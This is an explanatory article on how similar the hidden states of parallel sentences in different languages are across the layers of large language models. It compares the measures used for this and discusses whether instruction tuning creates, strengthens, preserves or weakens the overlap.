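# Overlap between languages in the layers of large language models, and the effect of instruction tuning

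## Multilingual models, layers and instruction tuning

A multilingual large language model is a neural network that handles text in many languages with a single set of learned numbers, called parameters. It turns text into lists of numbers, called vectors, and transforms them in a series of steps, called layers. The vectors for an English sentence and its Chinese translation start out different because the words are different, but they often become similar in the middle layers. Sentences that are translations of each other are called parallel sentences, and their overlap is how similar their vectors are. Researchers mostly call this cross-lingual alignment, which is unrelated to aligning AI with human values.

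Most people use these models only after instruction tuning, a further stage of training that turns a text predictor into something that answers requests. It is not obvious how this stage affects the overlap between languages. It could cause the overlap or have no effect on it.

### One sentence in two languages

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, use the unfinished sentence "This paper is so hard to" and its Chinese counterpart, 这篇论文太难, each of which could continue with the word for "write" in its own language. Suppose we give each sentence separately to Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model whose design Meta describes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model is decoder-only, meaning it predicts the next piece of text from the pieces before it.

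Those pieces are tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 28,000 of which Meta added for languages other than English. Even so, vocabularies cover some languages better than others. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) drew up lists of simple words for the older Llama 2, which has only 32,000 tokens. In their lists, 55% of the French words were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones. Parallel sentences can therefore have different numbers of tokens, and there is no general way to pair the tokens one to one.

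Next, the model looks up each token in a table that holds one fixed vector, called an embedding, for each vocabulary entry. In Llama 3 8B, an embedding has 4,096 numbers. At this stage, the vector depends only on the token, not on the rest of the sentence.

The vectors then pass through 32 layers. The vector that the model holds for a token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. A layer does not replace the hidden state; it adds to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, writes the step as a sum, which in simplified notation is:

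*hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ*

Here *hₗ* is the hidden state after layer *l*, *aₗ* is the contribution of an attention block and *fₗ* that of a feed-forward block. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that attention gathers information from the hidden states of the current and earlier tokens, weighting some more than others. The feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately. Since attention doesn't use later tokens, only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole sentence.

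After the last layer, the model multiplies that final hidden state by another table, the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns the 128,000 scores into probabilities. If the model predicts well, "write" ranks high after the English text and its Chinese equivalent ranks high after the Chinese text.

Models have different numbers of layers, so layer numbers can't be compared directly between models. Relative depth, a layer's position divided by the number of layers, allows the comparison. A relative depth of 0.5 is layer 16 in the 32-layer Llama 3 8B and layer 40 in the 80-layer Llama 3 70B. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) defines the middle as depths from 0.25 up to 0.75, which covers layers 8 to 23 in a 32-layer model. Other researchers use different boundaries, but "middle layers" usually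 means roughly this range.

### Why the ends depend on the language and the middle need not

The first layers take token embeddings as input, and the English token for "paper" has a separate embedding from the Chinese characters for it. When a word is split into several tokens, the early layers also have to combine them, a task that differs between languages.

The constraint is stricter at the output end, where the final hidden state alone determines the probabilities for the next token. If the English and Chinese texts had identical final states, the model would have to continue them identically and could not finish one in English and the other in Chinese. The last layers must therefore represent the two texts differently.

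Training scores only the model's output, so a middle hidden state can take any form that the later layers can use. In one task, Wendler and colleagues had Llama 2 translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese. The model starts from French tokens and has to end on a Chinese one, but in between it could work with something closer to the idea of a flower. Their conceptual model therefore has three stages: an "input space", a "concept space" and an "output space". Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, summarize recent research similarly: early layers map the input into a shared space, middle layers operate there, and late layers project the result into a particular language.

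A multilingual model could share one region of its vector space across languages, or it could reserve a separate region for each language and repeat the same work in each. Wu and colleagues describe the second possibility before arguing for the first. Sharing seems efficient, since what the model learns in one language would then help with the others, but the architecture doesn't enforce it, so whether a given model shares has to be measured.

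Each layer receives only the hidden states produced by the layer before it. For a model to continue a Chinese text in Chinese, at least one token's hidden state at every layer, including the middle ones, must therefore contain some information about which language to produce.

### From base model to instruct model

Pretraining comes first and is by far the larger stage. The model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text, which came to 15.6 trillion tokens for the largest Llama 3 model. The resulting base model can continue a document in many languages, but it does not reliably respond to a question with an answer.

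Everything after that is post-training. It starts with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example requests with good answers. In Llama 3's case, only the tokens of the answer count towards the error. Preference training usually follows. It uses two answers to the same request, one of which a person or another model has judged better, and makes the better one more probable relative to the other. Meta used a preference training method called direct preference optimization, and went through six rounds of fine-tuning and preference training. Some developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and is updated according to the score each one receives.

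Developers often release both a base model and a post-trained version, called the instruct model. The two normally have the same number of layers and the same vector size, so researchers can compare them layer by layer. However, this comparison measures the effect of post-training as a whole. To isolate the effect of instruction tuning, researchers have to apply only that stage to a base model.

Instruction data is often less multilingual than pretraining data, and Llama 3 is a clear case:

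| Stage of Llama 3's training | Multilingual share |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8% of tokens |
| Instruction tuning | 3.01% of examples |
| Preference training | 5.19% of comparisons |

Counting examples rather than tokens overstates the multilingual share of the instruction data. The multilingual examples average about 520 tokens, compared with 846 across all examples, so they make up a little under 2% of the tokens. Meta's pipeline sorted web documents into 176 languages, while the multilingual instruction data targeted only seven: German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai.

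The main reason is that instruction data is harder to come by than web text. Finnish web text already exists, but somebody has to write, generate or translate Finnish requests and good answers to them. *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025), an account of post-training a Finnish model, notes that such data is harder to obtain than English data. Machine translation is a shortcut, but Meta mostly avoided it because it feared stilted language and cultural bias carried over from English. It made an exception for mathematical reasoning problems. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a highly multilingual base model whose developers concentrated their instruction tuning on Catalan, Spanish and English, with English still having by far the largest share.

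The pattern has exceptions, and "less multilingual" can refer to either the number of languages or the share of multilingual data. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes an open Swiss model pretrained on 1,811 languages and post-trained on only 149. But roughly 40% of the pretraining data was not in English, while about 57% of the instruction examples belong to categories that the team labels multilingual or regional. By share, Apertus's instruction data is if anything more multilingual than its pretraining data. A finding about Llama 3 may not carry over to a model tuned this way.

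### Four rival answers

Instruction tuning might create the overlap, strengthen it, leave it unchanged, or weaken it. Each possibility would look different on a plot of overlap against relative depth for the base and instruct models. Overlap must be measured as how much more similar parallel sentences are than unrelated ones, because training can make all hidden states more alike regardless of meaning.

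| Instruction tuning… | Base model's curve | Instruct model's curve |
|---|---|---|
| creates the overlap | flat, near the level of unrelated sentences | a hump in the middle layers |
| strengthens it | a hump in the middle layers | a higher or wider hump |
| leaves it as it was | a hump in the middle layers | nearly the same hump |
| weakens it | a hump in the middle layers | a lower or narrower hump |

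Each answer is plausible before looking at the evidence. Tuning trains a model to do the same tasks in several languages, such as summarizing a text or answering a question, and that might lead it to process the languages alike. This would favour the first two answers. No change is plausible because tuning is small in scale. Meta fine-tuned its largest models for 8,500 to 9,000 steps, with adjustments much smaller than those at the peak of pretraining. A model could learn to answer a prompt rather than continue it through changes near the output, while its middle layers hardly change. Small adjustments can still add up, so this is only a presumption.

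Tuning on mostly English data could either raise or lower the overlap between languages. Bayazit and colleagues thought it plausible that tuning on less multilingual data would pull the intermediate states towards English. If the states for every language moved towards the English ones, overlap would rise. But if tuning mainly changed how the model handles English and left the Chinese states where they were, the two would move apart and overlap would fall.

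The four answers also need different amounts of evidence. A clear hump in one base model is enough to refute the first answer for that model. The answer "leaves it as it was" is harder to establish, because a change could occur in languages or layers that nobody measured, or be too small for the measure to detect. The answer may also vary from model to model.

Qian and Scherrer chose a base model so that its behaviour would reflect what it had learned in pretraining "rather than alignment". By alignment they mean post-training, not similarity between languages' representations.

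Overlap between languages matters in practice because it may affect whether what a model learns in one language carries over to others. This applies to knowledge, such as a fact that appears only in English text but is asked about in Finnish, to skills such as mathematics, and to safety training, which may teach a model to refuse dangerous requests in only a handful of languages. *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) treats similarity in the middle layers as a likely route for such transfer. If pretraining produces this similarity and instruction tuning preserves it, developers who tune mostly in English can hope that some of the effect will spread to other languages. If tuning produces it, languages missing from the instruction data may be left out, and if English-heavy tuning weakens it, developers are undermining the transfer they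 rely on. However, *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers* (2026) warns that more overlap can make a model lose information specific to a language or culture.

### Overlap and separability

Separability is how well one can identify the input language from the hidden state alone. It can be high even when languages overlap, meaning that sentences in different languages have very similar hidden states. This is possible because a hidden state has thousands of numbers, and most of them could vary with meaning while a few vary with language. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022) describes "language-neutral" and "language-sensitive" axes within one space.

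In a toy example, each sentence is represented by two numbers instead of 4,096, the first for language and the second for meaning. Five English sentences sit at (0, 1) through (0, 5), and their Chinese translations sit at (10, 1) through (10, 5). For any English sentence, the nearest Chinese sentence is its translation. Roy, Constant and colleagues (2020) call this weak alignment in *LAReQA*. But the two languages are ten units apart, so the nearest neighbours of (0, 3) overall are the unrelated English sentences at (0, 2) and (0, 4), each one unit away.

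If the Chinese column moves to 0.5, each translation is half a unit from its English original, closer than any unrelated sentence in either language. Roy and colleagues call this strong alignment. The languages are still perfectly separable, because a line at 0.25 sorts every sentence correctly. They would become inseparable only if the Chinese column moved all the way to 0. Roy and colleagues mention this stricter condition, the removal of every trace of the original language, but set it aside.

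This matters when studies seem to contradict each other. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, test whether hidden states are organized by language or by content by checking which language's average each sentence is closest to. In the toy example with the Chinese column at 0.5, every sentence is closest to its own language's average, but only by a small margin. The test would therefore indicate organization by language, even though each sentence's nearest neighbour is its translation.

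The choice of measure can also decide which of the four answers a study supports. Suppose that instruction tuning moved the Chinese column from 10 to 0.5. A test of weak alignment would give a perfect score both before and after tuning, but a test of strong alignment would go from failure to success, making it look as if tuning had created the overlap.

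## How overlap between languages is measured

To measure overlap, researchers need parallel sentences, a way of turning each sentence into one vector per layer, and a formula for comparing the vectors. Studies differ in all three, and each choice can change the result.

The most common source of sentences is FLORES-200, which has the same sentences in about 200 languages: 997 in its development set and 1,012 in its test set. Researchers can therefore compare any two languages without going through English. *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs* uses 35 languages, which makes 1,190 directed pairs. Another source is PUD (Parallel Universal Dependencies), a set of 1,000 news and Wikipedia sentences that linguists have annotated for grammar in about twenty languages. *Converging to a Lingua Franca* (Zeng, Han and colleagues, 2024) used 100 Bible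 verses, which may well have appeared many times in a model's pretraining data. Tuning data can cause a similar problem. *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment* marks some of its scores as possibly inflated because the translation data used for tuning overlaps with FLORES.

The model then processes each sentence separately. If a sentence and its translation were in the same prompt, attention would carry information from the earlier one into the later one, and part of the measured similarity would come from copying. Researchers save the hidden states after every layer and usually compare the two languages at the same layer, which gives a curve of overlap against relative depth.

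### From token vectors to sentence vectors

Since the tokens of parallel sentences can't be paired one to one, researchers usually rely on pooling, which combines the hidden states of a sentence's tokens into one vector. Mean pooling takes the average over all *T* tokens:

*h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T*

Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) argue in *LinguaMap* that this method works well despite unequal tokenization, whereas comparing token by token adds noise. They acknowledge that the method hides differences between individual tokens.

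Mean pooling doesn't entirely remove the effect of tokenization. If a tokenizer splits a word into five pieces, that word counts five times in the average, and the hidden states of the first few pieces reflect only the beginning of the word. Words are split this way more often in languages that the vocabulary covers badly. Some of the low overlap in low-resource languages may therefore come from the averaging rather than from how the model represents meaning.

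Last-token pooling uses only the final token's hidden state, because no other token's state can reflect the whole sentence. But the model also uses that state to predict the next token, and the final token is often just a full stop. Two sentences that end with the same punctuation mark can look similar for that reason alone. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues, 2025) therefore leaves out the last two tokens of every sentence. Chinese and Japanese have their own full stop, so the bias from shared punctuation varies between language pairs.

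Acevedo and colleagues tested how much the choice of pooling matters, using English and Italian sentences from novels and DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. One of their measures, neighbour overlap (defined below), runs from 0 to 1. It peaked at about 0.1 for the last token, 0.2 for the last 20 tokens joined end to end, and 0.4 for the average of those 20. All three peaks were in the central layers, so pooling changed the peak's height much more than its position, and heights can't be compared between studies that pool differently.

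Some measures use individual tokens instead of sentence vectors. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) compares every token of a sentence with every token of its translation and scales the result by the similarities within each language. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) used tokens for some of their measures, sampling 10,000 per language so that a language whose words split into many pieces would not contribute more tokens than the others.

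### Crowded vectors and a worked example

Most comparisons start from the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

*cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)*

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Their lengths don't affect it.

The hidden states of language models tend to point in similar directions, which is called anisotropy. Holmström and colleagues drew 5,000 random pairs of hidden states at the layer where each of their 21 base models had the most overlap. The average cosine ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 across models. A cosine of 0.95 between translations is therefore weak evidence of overlap by itself, since unrelated text can score just as high. Outlier dimensions, a few coordinates that behave very differently from the rest, contribute to anisotropy. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language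 Models* (2023) found that some of these dimensions make it harder to match sentences across languages in older multilingual models.

In a small example of the effect, sentences A and B each exist in languages E and F, and their vectors have three coordinates. The first is a component that all the vectors share, the second represents meaning, and the third represents language.

| | Language E | Language F |
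|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | (10, 1, 3) | (10, 1, −3) |
| Sentence B | (10, −1, 3) | (10, −1, −3) |

Every vector has a squared length of 110, so each cosine is a dot product divided by 110:

- A in E and A in F (translations): (100 + 1 − 9) / 110 = 0.836
- A in E and B in E (different sentences, same language): (100 − 1 + 9) / 110 = 0.982
- A in E and B in F (different sentences, different languages): (100 − 1 − 9) / 110 = 0.818

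All three are high because the shared coordinate contributes 100 to every dot product. Translations are slightly more alike than unrelated sentences in different languages, but much less alike than unrelated sentences in the same language.

### Measures that compare vectors across languages

**Cosine with a baseline.** The simplest correction for anisotropy is to subtract the cosine of unrelated pairs. If *eᵢ* and *fᵢ* are the vectors of sentence *i* in the two languages, then:

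*gap = mean of cos(eᵢ, fᵢ) − mean of cos(eᵢ, fⱼ) for i ≠ j*

In the example, the gap is 0.836 − 0.818 = 0.018. Researchers define the baseline in slightly different ways. Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, average over all pairs, including the translations. This would halve the gap in the example but makes almost no difference with 1,012 sentences. *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni* (2026) shuffles the translations so that no sentence is paired with its own. Tamo and colleagues' formulas have no baseline, so the height of their curves is hard to interpret.

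The gap leaves out pairs within one language, so it can't show whether the languages form separate clusters. It still depends on the size of the shared component. If the first coordinate were 100 instead of 10 and the meaning and language coordinates stayed the same, the cosine of translations would rise to 0.998 and the gap would fall to 0.0002. If instruction tuning only enlarged the shared component, overlap would therefore appear to increase when measured by raw cosines but decrease when measured by the gap.

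**Translation retrieval accuracy.** Here the task is to find a sentence's translation among all the sentences in the other language:

*accuracy = share of sentences i for which cos(eᵢ, fᵢ) > cos(eᵢ, fⱼ) for every j ≠ i*

Retrieval accuracy in the example is 100%, because 0.836 is higher than 0.818. It depends only on the ranking, so enlarging the shared component has no effect. *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment* uses retrieval because ranking the translation first matters more than its exact distance. The drawback is that ranking first by a small margin counts as much as ranking first by a large one. Scores also depend on the number of candidates. With 1,012 candidates, random guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time.

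Some sentences are also "hubs", the nearest neighbour of many unrelated sentences, and they crowd out correct translations. A common correction, cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), penalizes vectors that are close to everything:

*CSLS(eᵢ, fⱼ) = 2 cos(eᵢ, fⱼ) − r(eᵢ) − r(fⱼ)*

Here *r* is a vector's average cosine similarity with its nearest neighbours in the other language, usually the ten nearest. *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment* uses a related correction based on a ratio.

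Ordinary retrieval tests only weak alignment, because every candidate is in the other language. For strong alignment, *Multilingual Transformer Encoders* (2022) requires a word to be more similar to its translation than to any other word in its own language, so that cos(eᵢ, fᵢ) > cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) for every j ≠ i. The example fails this test completely, because 0.836 is less than 0.982. *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2024), a survey, describes strong alignment as very difficult to achieve. It may still be the more useful test, because *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers* (2023) found that strong alignment correlated better than weak alignment with how well a skill learned in one language carried over to another.

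**Linguistic Regions Development Score (LRDS).** Zeng and colleagues designed this score to measure how strongly vectors cluster by language:

*LRDS = mean cosine of different sentences in the same language − mean cosine of different sentences in different languages*

A score near zero means language makes little difference to similarity. In the example, the score is 0.982 − 0.818 = 0.164, nine times the gap between translations and unrelated sentences.

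LRDS does not take translations into account, so it could be zero in a model that mixed the languages thoroughly but gave translations nothing in common. Zeng and colleagues therefore paired it with a second score, essentially the cosine gap above. LRDS also shrinks as the shared component grows. With a first coordinate of 100, for example, it would be 0.0018. A value near zero can therefore mean that languages are mixed, or just that all vectors point in nearly the same direction.

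Zeng and colleagues applied LRDS to activations inside the feed-forward blocks rather than to hidden states. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, adapted it to hidden states and used it together with centered kernel alignment, described next. They averaged over tokens for LRDS but used only the last token for centered kernel alignment, so any disagreement between the two curves could come from this difference in pooling.

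**Interlingual Local Overlap (ILO)** pools the vectors of all the languages and finds each vector's five nearest neighbours. For each language, it takes the share of vectors with at least three other languages among their neighbours, and the share of other languages that appear in any of the neighbour lists. ILO is the harmonic mean of the two shares, averaged over languages. With 10,000 tokens per language, a single token with a neighbour from another language is enough to count that language in the second share, so the first share probably matters more. In the example, every vector's nearest neighbour is the other sentence in its own language. Like LRDS, ILO does not require neighbours to be translations, so two commas from different languages would count as much as two words with the same meaning.

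### Measures that compare patterns within each language

Other measures check whether the vectors for a set of sentences in language E are arranged in the same way as the vectors for their translations in F. These measures don't use the distance between an E vector and an F vector.

**Centered kernel alignment (CKA).** Let *X* be a table with one row for each sentence vector in E, and *Y* the same for F, with translations in matching rows. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is:

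*CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)*

The double bars denote the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two arrangements are identical apart from rotation, reflection, shift and overall size, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. In the example it is 1, because subtracting the averages removes the shared and language coordinates, leaving 1 for A and −1 for B in both languages.

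CKA can be high even when two languages don't share a representation space. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared models that had each learned a single language, with separate vocabularies and parameters. The average CKA in the last layer was 0.72 for FLORES translations, compared with 0.15 for shuffled ones. Sentence meaning evidently led the separate models to arrange their representations similarly. A CKA of 0.7 between two languages in one multilingual model is therefore weak evidence that the model represents them in the same place.

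Pooling also affects CKA. Zhou and colleagues' score rose to 0.78 when later tokens had more weight, and it was 0.38 for vectors of individual aligned words. The corresponding shuffled scores were 0.17 and 0.03, so each result needs its own baseline.

CKA can also be misleadingly high when vectors have many more coordinates than there are sentences. Acevedo and colleagues compared random vectors of 100,000 coordinates with versions that kept only some of them. With 2,500 samples, CKA was close to 1 even when the two shared only a small fraction of the coordinates.

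**Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap.** For each sentence, find its *k* nearest neighbours among the other sentences in E, and separately the *k* nearest neighbours of its translation in F. If *Eₖ(i)* and *Fₖ(i)* are the two lists, with translations counted as the same sentence, then:

*overlap = mean of |Eₖ(i) ∩ Fₖ(i)| / k*

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (Tezuka and Inoue, 2025) uses this measure with *k* = 5 and last-token pooling. The example's four vectors are too few to compute it. If the example had more sentences, and they differed only in the meaning coordinate, each would have the same neighbours in both languages and the overlap would be 1.

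The score depends heavily on *k* and on the number of sentences. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that it must reach 1 as *k* approaches the size of the whole set. In that paper's comparison of images with text, the overlap at a fixed *k* fell sharply on larger sets. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) found that the overlap stayed stable when *k* grew in proportion to the set. The difference between a score of 0.3 from 500 sentences and one of 0.2 from 5,000 may therefore come from the number of sentences rather than the models. Acevedo and colleagues also think the strict cut-off makes the measure underestimate similarity. With *k* = 5, for example, a sentence that is the fifth neighbour in one language and the sixth in the other doesn't count.

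**Information Imbalance.** This measure uses ranks and has no such cut-off. For each sentence *i*, find its nearest neighbour in E, then find that neighbour's rank *rᵢ* by distance from *i* in F:

*Δ(E → F) = 2 / (N − 1) × mean of rᵢ*

A lower Δ means more overlap, unlike with the other measures. If the nearest neighbour is always the same in both languages, every rank is 1, and with 1,000 sentences Δ is 0.002. If the arrangements are unrelated, the average rank is about half of *N* and Δ is about 1. Acevedo and colleagues confirmed this by shuffling translations, which gave a Δ close to 1 at every layer.

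Information Imbalance can differ by direction. Acevedo and colleagues illustrate this with *y* = *x²*. Numbers that are close in *x* are also close in *y*, but 3 and −3 have the same *y* while being far apart in *x*. Similarly, English hidden states could predict the neighbours of Italian sentences better than the reverse. CKA and neighbour overlap are symmetric, so they would not detect this difference. None of the three shows how far apart the languages are.

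### Subtracting the mean

Researchers can remove the shared component by subtracting the average of all vectors across languages, which is (10, 0, 0) in the example. They can instead subtract each language's own average, which is (10, 0, 3) for E and (10, 0, −3) for F. Both versions of A then become (0, 1, 0) and both versions of B become (0, −1, 0), so translations have identical vectors.

| | Original vectors | Minus overall mean | Minus each language's mean |
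|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, translations | 0.836 | −0.8 | 1 |
| Cosine, different sentences, same language | 0.982 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Cosine, different sentences, different languages | 0.818 | −1 | −1 |
| Cosine gap | 0.018 | 0.2 | 2 |
| LRDS | 0.164 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Retrieval within the other language | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Retrieval among all sentences | fails | fails | succeeds |
| CKA | 1 | 1 | 1 |
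| Language classifier | perfect | perfect | at chance |

Subtracting the overall mean removes the crowding but makes the split between languages look larger, because the language coordinate is then the largest one left. When Holmström and colleagues did this for ILO, the score changed by only 0.003 on average, so crowding did not inflate their scores much. However, subtracting the overall mean leaves differences between the languages' averages in place.

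Subtracting each language's mean removes those differences. In a real model, languages may also differ in how their vectors spread out, so a classifier might still identify the language afterwards. The means should come from parallel sentences. If the English sentences were about football and the Finnish ones about law, subtracting the means would also remove part of the difference in topic.

A high score after this subtraction shows that translations match apart from a constant shift for each language. That is a weaker finding than overlap in the original hidden states, which the next layer receives. CKA always includes this subtraction, because it centres the two tables separately.

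### Why measures disagree about the same layer

In the same layer, retrieval within the other language, CKA, neighbour overlap and Information Imbalance can show a near-perfect match between languages while LRDS, ILO and retrieval among all sentences show a clear split. This happens in the example because a constant shift between languages affects only the last three measures.

CKA and retrieval can also disagree. Suppose the meaning coordinate had the opposite sign in F, so that A was (10, −1, −3) and B was (10, 1, −3). CKA would still be 1, because it ignores reflections, but retrieval would pick the wrong sentence every time. If instruction tuning gave two languages the same orientation, retrieval could improve greatly while CKA stayed the same.

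Measures sometimes disagree because one of them has failed. When Acevedo and colleagues joined the vectors of 20 tokens end to end, each resulting vector had more than 143,000 coordinates. CKA then showed very high similarity in the first layers, while neighbour overlap and Information Imbalance showed little. The researchers suspect that the high CKA scores were an artefact of the number of coordinates. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found a related problem in comparisons between models. CKA seemed to rise with model size, but this trend largely disappeared after correction for the scores of shuffled data, while the trend in neighbour overlap remained. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that image and text models can agree on which items are close without agreeing on how close they are.

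Holmström and colleagues found another failure, in a score that first reduces the hidden states to the directions with the most variance. It then models each language as a cloud of points and counts the tokens that fit another language's cloud better than their own. Qwen3 8B got a misleadingly high score of 0.90 because the reduction kept only two of 4,096 directions and discarded the ones that held the information about language. The score can also understate overlap. It was 0.03 for both XGLM 4.5B, a multilingual model, and OPT 6.7B, which was trained mostly on English, while ILO was 0.44 for XGLM and 0.15 for OPT.

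CKA barely distinguished the 21 models, with scores from 0.58 to 0.73. Holmström and colleagues attribute this to the shared direction of the vectors, but that can't be the full explanation, because their formula subtracts each column's average, which removes any constant component. It seems more likely that the cause is a few high-variance directions, or having only 1,012 sentences for vectors with up to 5,120 coordinates.

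One way to judge a measure is by how well it predicts transfer, meaning how well a model trained on a task in one language does it in another. In Holmström and colleagues' comparison, ILO had a rank correlation of 0.90 with transfer, and CKA only 0.14. Idris and colleagues ran 816 transfer experiments with 12 African languages and smaller models of a different type. The average correlation was about 0.4 for both the cosine gap and retrieval, and 0.1 for CKA. These results count against using CKA to rank models or language pairs, but it may still locate the layers with the most overlap. In DeepSeek-V3, with averaged tokens, CKA peaked in the same central region as neighbour overlap and Information Imbalance.

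Idris and colleagues also found that comparing scores between models can be misleading. Within each of their three models, language pairs with a larger cosine gap had better transfer on a name recognition task, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.60. When they combined the data from all three models, the correlation became −0.18, because the model with the largest average gap had the worst transfer. A base model and its instruct version are much more alike than those three models, but a change in the cosine gap between them could still come from a change in anisotropy. Retrieval accuracy on the same sentences, with the same pooling, is less affected by this problem.

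## What similarity measurements find from layer to layer

Several research groups have measured overlap at every layer of large language models, using different measures, texts and languages. Liu and Niehues made the broadest comparison, with 35 languages, in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. In all four main studies, overlap is highest in the middle layers and lower near the input and output.

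| Study | Models | Languages | Measure | Baseline | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Llama 2, Llama 3, Baichuan 2, BLOOM (7B or 8B) | English and Chinese | Cosine gap, last token | Unrelated pairs | Probably base |
| Liu and Niehues | Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B | 35 languages, 1,190 directions | Retrieval accuracy, mean pooling | Chance, about 0.1% | Instruct |
| Tezuka and Inoue | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B | English with Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean | Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, last token | Unrelated pairs, for a separate cosine gap | Probably base, except Aya Expanse |
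| Acevedo and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 (1B, 3B, 8B), Qwen3 8B | English with up to 12 others | Information Imbalance, mostly averaged tokens | Shuffled translations, close to 1 | Probably instruct for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 |

### The hump in the middle layers

Wu and colleagues used 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences. They had noticed that models tend to switch back to their main language after a complete sentence, which would have confounded the comparison. They therefore added the start of a new sentence, "This represents" or its Chinese equivalent, after each one and took the hidden state of the last token. Other sentence openings gave similar results.

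In this design, all the English vectors come from the same final word, and so do all the Chinese ones, so raw cosines could be high whatever the sentences mean. After subtracting the average cosine of unrelated pairs at each layer, the researchers still found that translations were more alike than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. This hump appeared in Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are mainly English, in Baichuan 2, which is mainly Chinese, and in BLOOM, which has a more balanced mix of languages, so it evidently doesn't require one dominant language.

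Raw cosines can be higher in the middle layers for reasons unrelated to meaning. In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026), the average cosine between Finnish sentences and their English translations rises quickly between layers 4 and 6, stays high through the middle layers and drops sharply after layer 22. The cosine between Finnish sentences and random English ones follows the same pattern. Tezuka and Inoue plotted the difference between two such curves for their three models and found that it was also largest in the middle layers.

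Tezuka and Inoue also found that hidden states are more spread out in the middle layers, where overlap is greatest. They took 1,000 hidden states per language at each layer and counted the directions needed to account for 95% of the variation. It took relatively few directions in the first and last few layers, especially for Japanese and Korean, and more in the middle layers. This counts against another possible explanation for the rise in overlap, that the middle layers squeeze all the hidden states into a few directions.

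The exact position of the peak is less certain than its existence. In DeepSeek-V3, Information Imbalance is lowest, meaning overlap is highest, at a relative depth of about 0.6, and the same is roughly true of Llama 3.1 8B. But the low region is broad. When Acevedo and colleagues compared English hidden states from a central layer of Llama 3 8B with Hungarian ones from every layer of DeepSeek-V3, Information Imbalance was low at all depths from about 0.45 to 0.8. A difference of a few layers between two studies may therefore mean little.

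Overlap is also higher at the last layer than at the first. Acevedo and colleagues think this is because the last layer still needs some of the meaning computed in the middle layers to predict the next token.

### Larger and newer models

Acevedo and colleagues compared English and Italian sentences and found more overlap in larger models, mainly in the inner layers. Information Imbalance fell as the Llama 3 models grew from 1 to 3 to 8 billion parameters, and was lowest in the far larger DeepSeek-V3. The comparison among the Llama models is better evidence for an effect of size, because DeepSeek-V3 also differs from them in architecture and training data.

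Two newer models, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B, have curves of the same general shape. Acevedo and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on English and 12 other languages. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared English with Polish in OLMo 3 7B.

Mixture-of-experts models also provide indirect evidence. Each layer in these models has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares how several such models distribute Hebrew and English tokens among the experts. In two Qwen models, one of which had further pretraining, the two languages' distributions were most alike in the middle layers. In every model, they were least alike in the deepest layers. However, two languages could use the same experts equally often and still have very different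 hidden states.

### Which results come from base models

Liu and Niehues use "base" to mean models before their own task-specific fine-tuning. According to a footnote, these are the instruct versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, so the results can't show what the overlap was like before instruction tuning.

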